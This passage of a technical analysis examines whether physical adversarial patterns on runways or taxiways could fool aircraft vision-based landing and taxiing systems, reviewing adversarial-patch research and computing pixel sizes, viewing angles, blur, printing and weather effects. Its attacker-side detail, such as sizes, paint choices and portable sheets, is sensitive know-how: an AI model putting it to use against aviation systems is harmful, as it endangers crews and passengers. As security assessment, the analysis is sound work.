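| LARD | 2,120 | 3.8 × 0.2 pixels at 5,560 m | 143 × 7.5 pixels at 148 m |
| LARD 2.0 | 887 | 1.5 × 0.08 pixels at 6,000 m | 32 × 1.7 pixels at 280 m |
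| Daedalean flight tests | 2,319 | 6.3 × 0.3 pixels at 3,700 m | 42 × 2.2 pixels at 560 m |

At 6 km, the far limit of LARD 2.0, the pattern would change the brightness of two or three pixels by less than a tenth of the full range. A runway 45 m wide and 3 km long covers only about 7 by 16 pixels at that distance, and Bougacha and colleagues chose the image size so that runways would still be recognisable there. They measured average precision, which penalises both missed runways and false detections. One of their detectors scored 0.97 out of 1 when a box had to overlap the true one by half to count as correct, and 0.81 when it had to overlap by three-quarters. Both scores pool all distances, so they don't show how well the detector works at 6 km.

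In Daedalean's flight tests, the system engaged on the first approach about 1.9 nautical miles (3.5 km) from a runway 23 m wide and 975 m long. At that distance the whole runway covered about 15 by 35 pixels. A 10 m square on it would have been less than half a pixel tall.

The system is also more fragile when the runway covers few pixels. Balduzzi and colleagues found that one group of the images with the largest errors came from very long distances, where the runway was small and blurry. Its two sides look nearly parallel from there, and a slight error in the angle between them can produce a large error in the calculated position. A pattern that disturbed only a few pixels could therefore cause a large position error at long range, though it would still have to be large on the ground to disturb even those few.

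### What is left after cropping and shrinking

The pixel counts so far describe the camera's image, but many systems shrink the image before a network processes it. A common input size for YOLO, the family of detectors that Bougacha and colleagues trained, is 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a 4,096-pixel image to 640 pixels divides every length in it by 6.4. The 10 m pattern then shrinks from 35 by 1.9 pixels to 5.5 by 0.3 at 1,000 m, and from 118 by 6 to 18 by 1 at 300 m. A developer can avoid some of this loss by processing the image in pieces or at full size, so a claim about an attack must include both the network's input size and the camera's resolution.

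Daedalean's runway detector searches the full camera image, but the runway extractor receives only a 128 by 128 pixel crop. The crop is three times the size of a tight box around the runway, so the runway spans at most about 43 pixels in either direction, however close the aircraft is.

This limits how much a pattern gains from a closer view. On a runway 45 m wide, a pattern 10 m wide covers at most about 9.5 pixels across in the extractor's input, because the runway and the pattern appear larger at the same rate. If the runway is 2,500 m long and the pattern lies at its near end, a 10 m length spans about 0.3 pixels vertically at 2 nautical miles and 0.9 at 0.3 nautical miles, the near limit of the system's specified range. To be 10 pixels tall in that input, the pattern would have to be about 390 m long at 2 nautical miles and 130 m long at 0.3 nautical miles.

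Balduzzi and colleagues tested which parts of this small picture affect the result by blurring one square of 8 by 8 pixels at a time and recording how far the calculated position moved. The network was most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon. When the aircraft is at 0.3 nautical miles, a square that size covers about 8 m by 100 m of pavement at the near end of the 45 m runway above. In a separate test, blurring the runway nearly always caused much larger errors than blurring everything around it, which suggests that a pattern beside the runway would have less influence than one on it. Blur is a crude disturbance, though, and a computed pattern might cause larger errors with fewer pixels.

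In terms of size, the detector is the easier target because it works on the full image. An attacker who only wants to stop the guidance has more pixels to use than one who wants to shift the calculated position without the crew noticing.

### Taxiing

On the ground, the camera is metres from the surface instead of hundreds of metres. Suppose the example camera is 3 m above a taxiway and a marking 1 m square lies 10 m ahead. The marking is about 17 degrees below the camera's horizontal, so foreshortening reduces its apparent length only about 3.5-fold, and it covers about 340 by 98 pixels. With a hundredth of the painted area, it covers 45 times as many pixels as the 10 m square does at 300 m on approach.

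An airliner's camera may be higher and aimed further ahead, but at twice the height and distance, the marking would still cover 170 by 49 pixels. Foreshortening flattens anything far along the taxiway. With the camera at 3 m, the same marking 50 m ahead covers about 71 by 4 pixels.

A painted taxiway centreline can be as narrow as 15 cm, and at 10 m it is about 51 pixels wide in the example camera's image. The network has to follow this small marking, so an attacker doesn't need a pattern as large as runway numerals to compete with it. One person could carry a 1 m square sheet under an arm.

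Shrinking the image can still remove most of the detail, as in the runway alignment aid with the 8-by-16 grid that Paul and colleagues analysed. If sixteen columns shared the full width of a 4,096-pixel image, each would be 256 pixels wide. The 1 m marking 10 m ahead would then be little more than one cell across, and no fine texture could survive. But because only the brightest pixels count towards each cell, a small white mark can brighten a cell more than its area would suggest. An intricate printed pattern would therefore be useless against such a system, and a few plain strokes of white paint might work better.

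## Whether a pattern survives a changing viewpoint

The camera on an approaching aircraft is moving, so a pattern big enough to register still has to work from many positions. Between 3,000 m and 300 m from the runway, the pattern's image becomes ten times as wide. Researchers argued in 2017 about whether any printed pattern could keep working through that sort of change. Later tests showed that some can, but over a limited range of views. The view from the glide path is well outside the range that most of those tests covered.

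### How the view changes on approach

An aircraft holding a 3-degree glide path flies straight at the point where that path meets the ground, so its camera sees a marking there at the same 3-degree angle throughout the descent. The marking grows but keeps its proportions. Its apparent size doubles each time the distance halves, so it looks ten times as large at 300 m as at 3,000 m.

Markings elsewhere also change shape. The camera sees the near end of the runway at an angle of 3.3 degrees from 3,000 m away and 5.8 degrees from 300 m, so a pattern there becomes ten times as wide in the image but nearly eighteen times as tall. Perspective also makes a long pattern taper. The far edge of a pattern 50 m long looks about 2 per cent narrower than its near edge from 3,000 m, and 14 per cent narrower from 300 m. These changes are predictable because airports publish their approach angles and runway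 layouts.

Wind, piloting and the type of aircraft are less predictable. Developers of landing systems define the positions and orientations in which a system has to work, and that range shows how much the view can vary. Ducoffe and colleagues based a "generic landing approach cone" on aeronautical standards. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) includes a requirement that the system permit a landing from anywhere inside the same cone. Bougacha and colleagues later widened most of the limits.

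| | Generic cone | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the path above the ground | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Angle to either side of the centreline | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Nose left or right of the runway's direction | up to 10° | up to 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Nose below or above the horizon | 8° below to level | 15° below to 5° above |
| Roll to either side | up to 10° | up to 10° in the last 2.5 km |

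The first two rows describe where the aircraft is, and the other three describe which way it points. Turning a camera without moving it changes where a pattern appears in the image but hardly changes its shape. In a crosswind, for example, pilots point the nose partly into the wind to stay on the centreline. In a crosswind of 10 metres per second, they need to turn about 9 degrees at an airliner's approach speed, and about 18 degrees in a light aircraft flying half as fast. With the example camera from the previous section, a 9-degree turn moves the runway about 550 pixels sideways in the image but stretches it by only 2 or 3 per cent. Software that crops the image around the runway removes most of the sideways shift.

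Cropping does not remove roll, which tilts the whole picture. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, attribute up to 5 degrees of roll to ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, and 10 to 15 degrees to heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres. They rotated 100 runway images from LARD 2.0 and searched for the angle that most disrupted the calculated position. They counted a failure when the system lost the runway or misplaced the aircraft by over a kilometre. At distances under 2,600 m, searching up to roughly 15 degrees of roll made the system fail on more than 90 per cent of images. Further out, reaching that failure rate took about 30 degrees. They tested no adversarial patterns, but their result shows that roll, which an attacker on the ground cannot control, affects the network's output even on a clean image.

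Moving the aircraft sideways distorts a flat pattern much more, because the view is so shallow. If the camera is *y* metres to one side of a marking and *h* metres above it, lines painted along the runway lean in the image by an angle whose tangent is *y*/*h*. An aircraft 1,000 m away on the glide path is about 52 m up, so a 10 m sideways error makes the lines lean by 11 degrees. At 300 m, the same error makes them lean by 32 degrees. At 3 degrees above the ground and 3 degrees to the side, which is the edge of the LARD 2.0 range, the lean is 45 degrees and a square pattern looks like a slanted parallelogram. Height also changes the pattern's shape. At a given distance, a flat pattern looks 2.9 times as tall from a 5.2-degree path as from a 1.8-degree path.

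Camera height, lens and usual approach angle differ between aircraft types. An attacker targeting one known aircraft on a regular route therefore needs a pattern that works from fewer views than an attacker targeting whatever lands next.

A marking's apparent shape changes more during taxiing than on approach. For a camera 3 m above the ground, a marking 50 m ahead lies about 3 degrees below the horizontal, and at 5 m it lies 31 degrees below. Between those distances, its image becomes about nine times as wide and more than seventy times as tall, so a pattern on a taxiway has to work in several quite different shapes.

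### The 2017 dispute about stop signs

The claim that movement defeats these patterns comes from research on road signs. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues pointed out in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier experiments had photographed each printed pattern from one short distance. They altered images of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, the most effective alteration reduced the share of signs that a detector found from 65 to 29 per cent. At 1.5 m, the effect almost disappeared, with the detector finding 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones.

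The team then fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread an altered sign. In the one case the team describes, the detector reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could overcome a few misread frames by using the majority reading across frames.

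Their evidence was weaker than their title implied. At 1.5 m the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Some of the coarser patterns, made against a different network, worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, which suggests that each pattern had a best distance, not necessarily the shortest. The team acknowledged doing only one simple experiment on viewing angle. Most importantly, they computed each pattern for a single image and left open whether a pattern could be made to work from many views.

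Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) replied the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced expectation over transformation, a method that optimises a pattern over many simulated views instead of one. Suppose *T* is a chosen collection of views, *t*(*x*) is the pattern *x* as it looks in one of those views, and *S* is the network's score for the wrong answer. The method searches for the *x* that gives the highest average of *S*(*t*(*x*)) over *T*, usually with a penalty for visible changes. A pattern that depends on one exact view has a low average score, so the method favours features that persist as the view changes.

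In the revised version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues tested the method on solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and took 100 photographs while walking around it. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in 2. A baseball made the same way was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

The method offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen collection, and a pattern that works well on average can still fail at some distances. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider collection of views generally requires a more conspicuous change to the object. They designed the turtle to work at any rotation, but only over camera distances that varied by a factor of 1.2. In their tests on flat images, the largest view was about 1.6 times the size of the smallest. By comparison, a runway pattern becomes ten times larger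 in the camera image as an aircraft on approach closes from 3,000 m to 300 m.

Another reply, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), used real road signs. The researchers optimised their patterns using simulated views and photographs taken from different distances and angles. A classifier then identified a stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" in all fifteen laboratory views, taken from 1.5 to 12 m away and up to 60 degrees off centre. In video from a car driving towards the sign, it made the same error in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames.

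The Illinois team disagreed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017). They ran two widely used detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A classifier only labels a picture, whereas a detector also has to find the object in a larger scene. Eykholt's group had cropped each sign out of the frame by hand before classifying it, and Lu's team argued that cropping and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle. When Eykholt's group used looser, partly random crops, the stickers still produced the intended error about 70 per cent of the time on the same classifier.

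Two months later, three of the four sceptics published patterns that did fool detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that only their most extreme design had a clear effect once printed. The detector found that sign in 37 per cent of frames, compared with 74 per cent for a real sign nearby. Two less extreme designs fooled it almost every time in digital tests but made little difference on the road. Signs were hardest to hide at close range, which suggests that hiding a runway until touchdown would be difficult.

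By mid-2018, other groups had attacked detectors without cropping the images by hand. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to a detector and photographed the printed signs indoors from 1.5 to 12 m, at angles of up to 60 degrees. The detector mistook one of the more conspicuous signs for a person in 87 per cent of the test views. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to detectors and reported signs that the detectors missed at varying distances and perspectives.

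The July 2017 paper is therefore good evidence about patterns computed for one view, but not against patterns designed for a moving camera. *ShapeShifter* worked over an eightfold range of distances, close to the tenfold range on approach, but at much easier angles. A flat sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera still shows half its width, while a flat pattern seen from the glide path shows about 5 per cent of its length.

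The cropping behind the objection helps the attacker in one part of a landing system. Daedalean's software automatically does the cropping that Eykholt's group did by hand, so a pattern's width in the runway extractor's input hardly changes during the approach. The runway detector uses the uncropped image, so an attack on it has to work across the full change in size.

### Measuring where a fixed pattern works

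A single success rate may not show which views make a pattern fail. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead measure the "operational envelope", the set of distances, angles and other viewing conditions in which a fixed pattern still works. Mapping it with photographs alone would take thousands of them for each pattern, so they use a computer model of each real scene.

The researchers first photograph an object and its surroundings from many positions. Software converts the photographs into a three-dimensional model made of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. The model can produce a realistic picture from a new camera position. The researchers compute a patch for one photograph, the "anchor view", and fix the patch to the object's surface in the model. They can then move the virtual camera and record the positions from which the patch fools a network.

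To check the model against real photographs, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They collected about 305 images per scene, estimated the camera's position for each photograph of a printed patch, and rendered the model from the same position. They also ran the usual pasted-image test, which warps a flat picture of the patch to match the camera's view and pastes it into a clean image. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the percentage of images to which a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

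| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | AdvScene model | Pasted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
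| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |

Within 1 m, the printed patches worked in most views from nearly straight ahead but almost never beyond 45 degrees. The pasted-image test wrongly predicted success in about 60 per cent of these steep views. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to pasting, which preserves the patch's front-on appearance even where a patch on a real surface would be seen from the side.

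Between 1 and 3 m, however, success beyond 45 degrees was 66.9 per cent, the highest figure for printed patches in the table, and the pasted-image test underestimated success instead of overestimating it. A steep angle therefore does not defeat a patch by itself. The paper does not explain the contrast. Each row pools several objects, so a different mix of objects could account for some of it.

The model's headline accuracy can also mislead. Overall, printed patches succeeded in 45.3 per cent of photographs and the model predicted 46.0 per cent, which the paper reports as 99.3 per cent consistency. That figure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 m, where the object covers fewer pixels, the model overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. A landing camera's target also covers few pixels for most of an approach.

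Yuan and Zhang then used the model on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with more than 2,400 rendered views of each. Success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved or turned away from it. Roll mattered less than the other changes because it barely alters the patch's size and outline. Larger patches worked better overall but still failed at some distances and angles. In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side.

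Patches made without expectation over transformation had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Most of the improvement came from simulating changes in position and perspective, and simulating blur alone had almost no benefit. Widening the range of simulated views helped up to a point, after which the gains were inconsistent. A patch computed for an object in one scene had little effect on the same kind of object in another scene. If the same is true of runways, an attacker would need a separate pattern for each airport.

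### From a tilted sign to a runway

A camera on a 3-degree glide path views a flat runway pattern at about 87 degrees from the perpendicular. The 0.2 per cent result does not prove that such a pattern would fail, because the steepest rows in the table cover everything beyond 45 degrees, and a flat surface keeps 71 per cent of its apparent length at 45 degrees but only 5 per cent at 87. The result for 1 to 3 m is also evidence against that conclusion.

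More importantly, nobody designed those patches for shallow views. The simulated views used to compute them included rotations of up to 20 degrees within the image, sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original, and slight perspective distortion. An attacker at an airport could optimise the pattern for the glide path instead and stretch it along the runway, but would have to paint a much larger area.

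An approach is also more repeatable than a drive past a sign. A sign 4 m to one side of a car's path is about 5 degrees off centre from 50 m away and 39 degrees from 5 m away. A marking at an aircraft's aiming point stays at the same viewing angle while the aircraft is on the glide path. A pattern that has to work over a narrower range of angles should be able to be less conspicuous, according to the trade-off that Athalye and colleagues describe, but the attacker still has to deal with the tenfold change in size.

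That advantage depends on the aircraft staying close to its intended path, since being 10 m to one side noticeably skews the pattern. An accurate autopilot would make the view more predictable for an attacker than a pilot flying by hand would. But if the attack steered the aircraft off the centreline, the view would change and the pattern might stop working.

Viewpoint change is therefore a serious obstacle, but not enough reason to dismiss an attack on a landing camera. A high success rate on images with the pattern pasted in doesn't establish that the attack would work, either. A flat runway is simple enough that a careful simulation can foreshorten a pattern correctly, and readers can check whether the researchers did so. Seen from 3 degrees above the runway, a flat square should look like a strip about one-nineteenth as tall as it is wide. If a patch on the runway looks roughly square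 in a test image, it represents either an upright board or a very long painted strip.

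## Motion blur, light, weather and printing

A test image can show a pattern in correct perspective and still be cleaner than anything an aircraft's camera would record. A real camera moves during the exposure, air and sunlight alter the contrast, and ink or paint can reproduce only some colours. These effects differ greatly in size. Motion blur is small on a steady approach, while patterns that were printed and photographed have lost anywhere from almost none to all of the effect they had as digital files.

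### Motion blur

Motion blur is the distance a point moves across the image while the shutter is open. From an aircraft moving at *v* metres per second, a point *D* metres away, at an angle *θ* from the direction of travel, appears to move at *v* sin(*θ*)/*D* radians per second. Multiplying by the focal length in pixels, *f*, and the exposure time in seconds, *t*, gives a blur of *ftv* sin(*θ*)/*D* pixels. If the camera also rotates at *ω* radians per second, the rotation adds at most about *ftω* pixels of blur near the centre of the image, whatever the point's distance.

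The table uses the example camera, with an *f* of 3,547, and an exposure of 5 milliseconds (ms). Balduzzi and colleagues report that this was the longest exposure Daedalean's camera allowed in the Florida flight tests.

| Motion | Blur in 5 ms |
|---|---|
| Approach at 70 m/s, point 1,000 m away and 1° from the direction of travel | 0.02 pixels |
| Approach at 70 m/s, near end of the runway from 300 m | 0.2 pixels |
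| Nose pitching at 5° per second | 1.5 pixels |
| Taxiing at 10 m/s with the camera 5 m up, point 50 m ahead | 0.4 pixels |
| Taxiing at 10 m/s with the camera 5 m up, point 10 m ahead | 7 pixels |

Forward speed causes little blur on approach because the aircraft is flying almost straight at the runway. The point where the glide path meets the ground stays still in the image, and everything else spreads outwards from it. This holds in a crosswind too, because the aircraft still travels along the centreline even when its nose points to one side. The camera can therefore record a pattern near that point, the part of the image that matters most, despite the aircraft's speed.

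Rotation is a bigger problem for an attacker. Pitching smears the image vertically, the direction in which a flat pattern already has the fewest pixels. A flat 10 m square seen from 1,000 m is 1.9 pixels tall, so a 1.5-pixel smear would remove nearly all the variation along its length. At 300 m, the same smear is a quarter of the pattern's height. An aircraft on a steady approach pitches too slowly to cause this much smear, but a gust or a sharp correction could briefly do so.

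The 7 pixels of blur during taxiing correspond to only 5 cm of aircraft movement in 5 ms, so the blur mainly affects details smaller than that. A marking 1 m long would be about 140 pixels tall at the same spot. If the software shrank the image from 4,096 to 640 pixels across, the blur would fall to about one pixel, and the resizing would remove about as much detail as the motion did.

Measurements from a car fit the same geometry. *TPatch* (2024) compared photographs taken from a car at 40 to 60 km/h in low light with simulated radial blur, which is weakest at the centre of the image. The best match had a blur strength of 0.02, on a scale where 0.1 corresponded to about 200 to 300 km/h. An aircraft landing at 70 m/s (about 250 km/h) is in that range, but its images blur less than a car's would at the same speed because it is much further from most of what it photographs than a car is from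 the roadside.

### Vibration and exposure

Researchers have measured the range of aircraft vibration, although the best figures are old. *Aerial Camera Vibration* (Carman, 1982) reported tests of survey cameras in eight aircraft, from light piston aircraft to a business jet. The crews flew over flashing lamps at night with the camera shutter open. Each flash left a dot on the film, and the spacing of the dots gave the camera's rate of rotation.

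The fastest rotation was usually between 10 and 50 milliradians per second, or about 0.6 to 2.9 degrees per second. In the example camera, that would produce 0.2 to 0.9 pixels of blur in 5 ms. An experimental mount that balanced the camera at its centre of gravity reduced the rate to 2.5 milliradians per second, which would reduce the blur to 0.04 pixels. Ordinary vibration would therefore soften a pattern only a few pixels tall but have little effect on a larger one.

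These cameras were a poor match for a modern landing camera because they were heavy film cameras pointing down, and the crews flew in smooth night air. A small digital camera fixed to the airframe could vibrate more, and turbulence would add rotation. But vibration reverses direction many times a second, so some frames would be much sharper than the worst one.

In bright sun, a camera can use a 1 ms exposure instead of 5 ms, which reduces every figure in the table to a fifth. At dusk, a developer has to choose between a longer exposure with more blur and a shorter one with a darker image. With a 20 ms exposure, the 5-degree-per-second pitch would produce about 6 pixels of blur. Daedalean kept the 5 ms limit and a fixed lens opening, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that the images looked darker than the scene did to the people aboard.

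### What printing changes

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can specify. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid on average. They then computed patches for vehicle roofs with idealised colours, and again with only the colours their printer could produce, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same.

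In simulation, the duller colours did not consistently weaken the attack. Average success rose from 65.5 to 77.5 per cent against DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel in an image. It fell from 55.3 to 43.4 per cent against CLIPSeg, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes, when the prompt was "a car".

The number of colours also mattered little. Against another network, SegFormer-B0, a palette of three colours succeeded 11.0 per cent of the time and a palette of 32 succeeded 12.6 per cent. The choice of hues mattered more, with success rates ranging from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent across three palettes that had the same number of colours and similar brightness and vividness. The team computed only one patch for each of these palettes, so small differences mean little. Still, these results don't suggest that an attacker limited to a few colours of paint would necessarily fail.

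Other practical limits can reduce an attack's success far more. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the colours of a 1.2 m patch, removed fine detail, smoothed the pattern and kept it close to an ordinary printed design, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent. An attacker who didn't care about the pattern's appearance could drop the last restriction, but staff would then be more likely to notice the patch.

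Smoothing an adversarial patch's pattern can make it more effective. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied how strongly their method penalised abrupt colour changes and measured the average reduction in the detector's confidence that a car was present. The reduction was 33 per cent with no penalty, 81 per cent with a moderate one, and 47 per cent with a very strong one, which left the patch almost a single colour. The tests were digital, so the improvement did not come from easier printing.

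*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to patches that hide people. Its patches consist of larger areas of uniform colour, which survive distance and resizing better, and the optimisation can adjust the boundaries of these areas. The patches worked better than earlier designs in digital tests and in physical tests with a screen and cardboard figures. Using more and smaller areas generally makes an attack stronger but less robust. At an airport, the sampling limit already forces an attacker towards fewer, larger areas.

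### From file to photograph

Several groups have compared digital patches with printed ones seen from above. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a detector with either a 1,189 by 841 mm sheet on the roof or three 3,200 by 200 mm strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

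The next table gives the percentage reduction in the detector's confidence. The figures for printed patches are based on average scores with and without the patch, so they are only roughly comparable with the digital ones.

| Scene and patch | Random pattern, digital | Computed patch, digital | Computed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof sheet | 29 | 71 | 66 to 80 |
| Street, ground strips | 22 | 81 | 25 and 57 |
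| Car park, roof sheet | 51 | 88 | 25 to 79 |

On the street, the roof sheet was almost as effective printed as it was digitally. The strips were the most effective digital design there, but they were less effective than the sheet once printed. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position around the car, while a roof sheet moves with the car. If they are right, a pattern on a runway should lose less of its effect when printed than one beside the runway, because its position is fixed relative to the object the network is meant to detect.

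Du and colleagues printed only computed patches, so their test doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering a roof with paper. This matters most in the car park, where a random digital pattern reduced confidence by 51 per cent and the weakest printed patch reduced it by only 25 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues included a plain design of the same size in their simulations for comparison, and about half to nine-tenths of the apparent success against object detectors came from having any object on the vehicle.

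Woo and Lee reuse the results of Du and colleagues' field test. Their table of printed results credits Du and colleagues and contains the same figures, and the numbers of video frames also match. The two papers are therefore not independent confirmation.

A RAND Corporation team's attack was much less successful. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed 4-foot (1.2 m) square patches to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and filmed the scene in the Californian desert, mostly from a drone at 400 feet (122 m). The patches did not work as intended in any frame, although digital patches had reduced one detector's average precision from 0.45 to zero.

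The patches partly worked in close-up phone photographs, so the prints themselves were not the whole problem. Scale is a more likely cause. The smaller patch computed from satellite images was 160 pixels wide at 30 cm per pixel, so it would have been 48 m wide on the ground, and the print was about a fortieth of that width. In a digital check, resizing a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size cancelled its effect. Hartnett and colleagues computed only one patch to work over a range of sizes, and doing so didn't improve the results. Their test is strong evidence that a patch can fail when its scale changes, but it provides only weak evidence about patches designed for the camera's viewing distance.

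Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without a decal, and 21 of the pairs matched heights covered by their simulation. None of the 21 attacks succeeded, so the true success rate was no higher than 13.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This result does not rule out the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent.

The printed attack failed in all 21 photographs, but the sample is too small to establish a large loss of effectiveness between simulation and print. If the simulation were exactly right, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7 per cent of the time. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, though, and those from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. Seven independent attempts would all fail about 41 per cent of the time.

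### Looking down compared with looking along a runway

In all these tests, the camera looked down on the pattern from about 120 m or less, rather than along a runway from hundreds or thousands of metres away. In the simulations of Shrestha and colleagues, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 28.9 per cent when the camera pointed within 10 degrees of straight down, and zero beyond 60 degrees. With the camera looking nearly straight down, the success rate was 69.1 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 m, but only 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 m.

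Those figures would be misleading as predictions for a runway, because the researchers computed the decals for views within 8 degrees of straight down and kept them at 2 m, the size of a vehicle panel. Patches in the same research also worked better when the task was narrower. A printable patch that had to work on many vehicles succeeded on 10 of 24 selected images, while patches computed separately for each image succeeded on all 24. A pattern for one runway and one approach path would fall between those cases.

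### Light, weather and wear

Researchers have measured the effects of some outdoor conditions on patches and only simulated or argued about others.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sun and shade | Printed roof sheets on the street reduced confidence by 75% in both for a grey car, and by 72% in sun and 80% in shade for a white one (Du and colleagues) |
| Time of day | In simulation, success was 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening (Shrestha and colleagues) |
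| Glare and dust | Both were present in the failed desert test, which did not isolate their effects (Hartnett and colleagues) |
| Rain, fog and snow | Software added them to digital images (Du and colleagues; Woo and Lee) |
| Wet pavement, night lighting, tyre rubber and wear | Argument and calculation only; none of these overhead studies tested them |

Haze reduces a pattern's contrast by an amount that can be estimated for an approach. If visibility *V* is the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent, the contrast left at distance *D* is about e^(−3*D*/*V*). With 10 km visibility, a pattern keeps 41 per cent of its contrast at 3 km, 74 per cent at 1 km and 91 per cent at 300 m. With 5 km visibility, the figures are 17, 55 and 84 per cent. Haze is therefore a serious obstacle to an attack that has to start far out, but a minor one near the runway. Over the 60 m between a drone and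 a car park, it would remove only about 2 per cent of the contrast in 10 km visibility, so overhead tests in clear air are of little use for judging its effect on an approach.

A low sun ahead of the aircraft can overload the camera's sensor, and the overloaded pixels record no detail. To prepare for this, Airbus's Wayfinder project adjusted its flight-simulator images to imitate overloaded pixels and the camera's exposure control, according to Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*. A sun behind the aircraft would instead light the pattern well.

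Water on the pavement would obscure a pattern far more for an approach camera than for a drone looking straight down. A smooth film of water reflects about 2 per cent of the light that strikes it from directly above, but about 72 per cent of light arriving at 3 degrees to the surface. From the glide path, standing water would look mostly like a reflection of the sky, with the pattern faint beneath it. Rough or grooved pavement breaks up the film, so the pattern would often be easier to see. Dry glossy plastic would reflect about as much as water, so an attacker using a printed sheet would need a matte finish.

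At night, an unlit pattern is nearly invisible until the aircraft's own lights reach it, so an attack could work only during a small part of the approach. During taxiing, those lights would illuminate a pattern at close range. Airport paint often contains glass beads that reflect light back towards its source, so an ordinary print could look dark beside real markings. Some landing systems also use more than visible light. Mobility Engineering Technology's *"Eyes" for the Autopilot* describes one with an additional infrared camera for poor visibility. If such a camera detects heat, a pattern made only of ink colours might not appear in its image.

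Tyres leave dark rubber where aircraft touch down, and it gradually covers markings until the airport removes it. A pattern in that area would lose contrast, while one near the threshold would usually collect less. Traffic and sunlight also wear and fade paint. These changes are slow compared with the hours between inspections at a busy airport, so they matter mainly for a disguised pattern or one at a quiet airfield. (Researchers have also tested the effect of tyre marks on TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing network, but that is a separate question from how rubber affects a pattern.)

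### When poor conditions help the attacker

Weather that obscures a pattern also obscures the real runway. Woo and Lee applied simulated weather, including fog, rain, snow and changes in brightness, to images of cars. Without any patch, the detector's average precision fell from 56 to 34 per cent, a loss of about two-fifths. The best patch reduced confidence by 86 per cent without the weather and 78 per cent with it, a loss of about one-eleventh. The exact ratio between these losses isn't reliable, because the two measures are different and the simulation was crude, with some images darkened almost to black. Even so, the weather weakened the detector at least as clearly as it weakened the attack.

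Patches computed with simulated weather were not clearly more robust than patches computed without it. Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee both found that the weather-trained patches reduced confidence less, in most cases even when the test images included weather. But in Woo and Lee's tests the weather-trained patches lowered average precision slightly more, which would make them the stronger attack by that measure. Woo and Lee's conclusion that weather training doesn't help therefore depends on which measure matters more to the reader.

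Bad weather can help an attacker who wants to hide the runway, because the runway is already hard to detect. Shifting the calculated position can be harder in bad weather, because the pattern has to keep enough contrast to produce a particular error while the system still accepts the image. Very poor conditions could make Daedalean's software switch off its guidance, which would end that attack before it had any effect.

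A vision system restricted to clear daylight, as Daedalean's was, gets limited protection from bad weather. It doesn't operate in much of the fog and darkness that would spoil an attacker's pattern, and clear daylight allows short exposures that keep motion blur low.

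## How long an attack has and what it does to the flight

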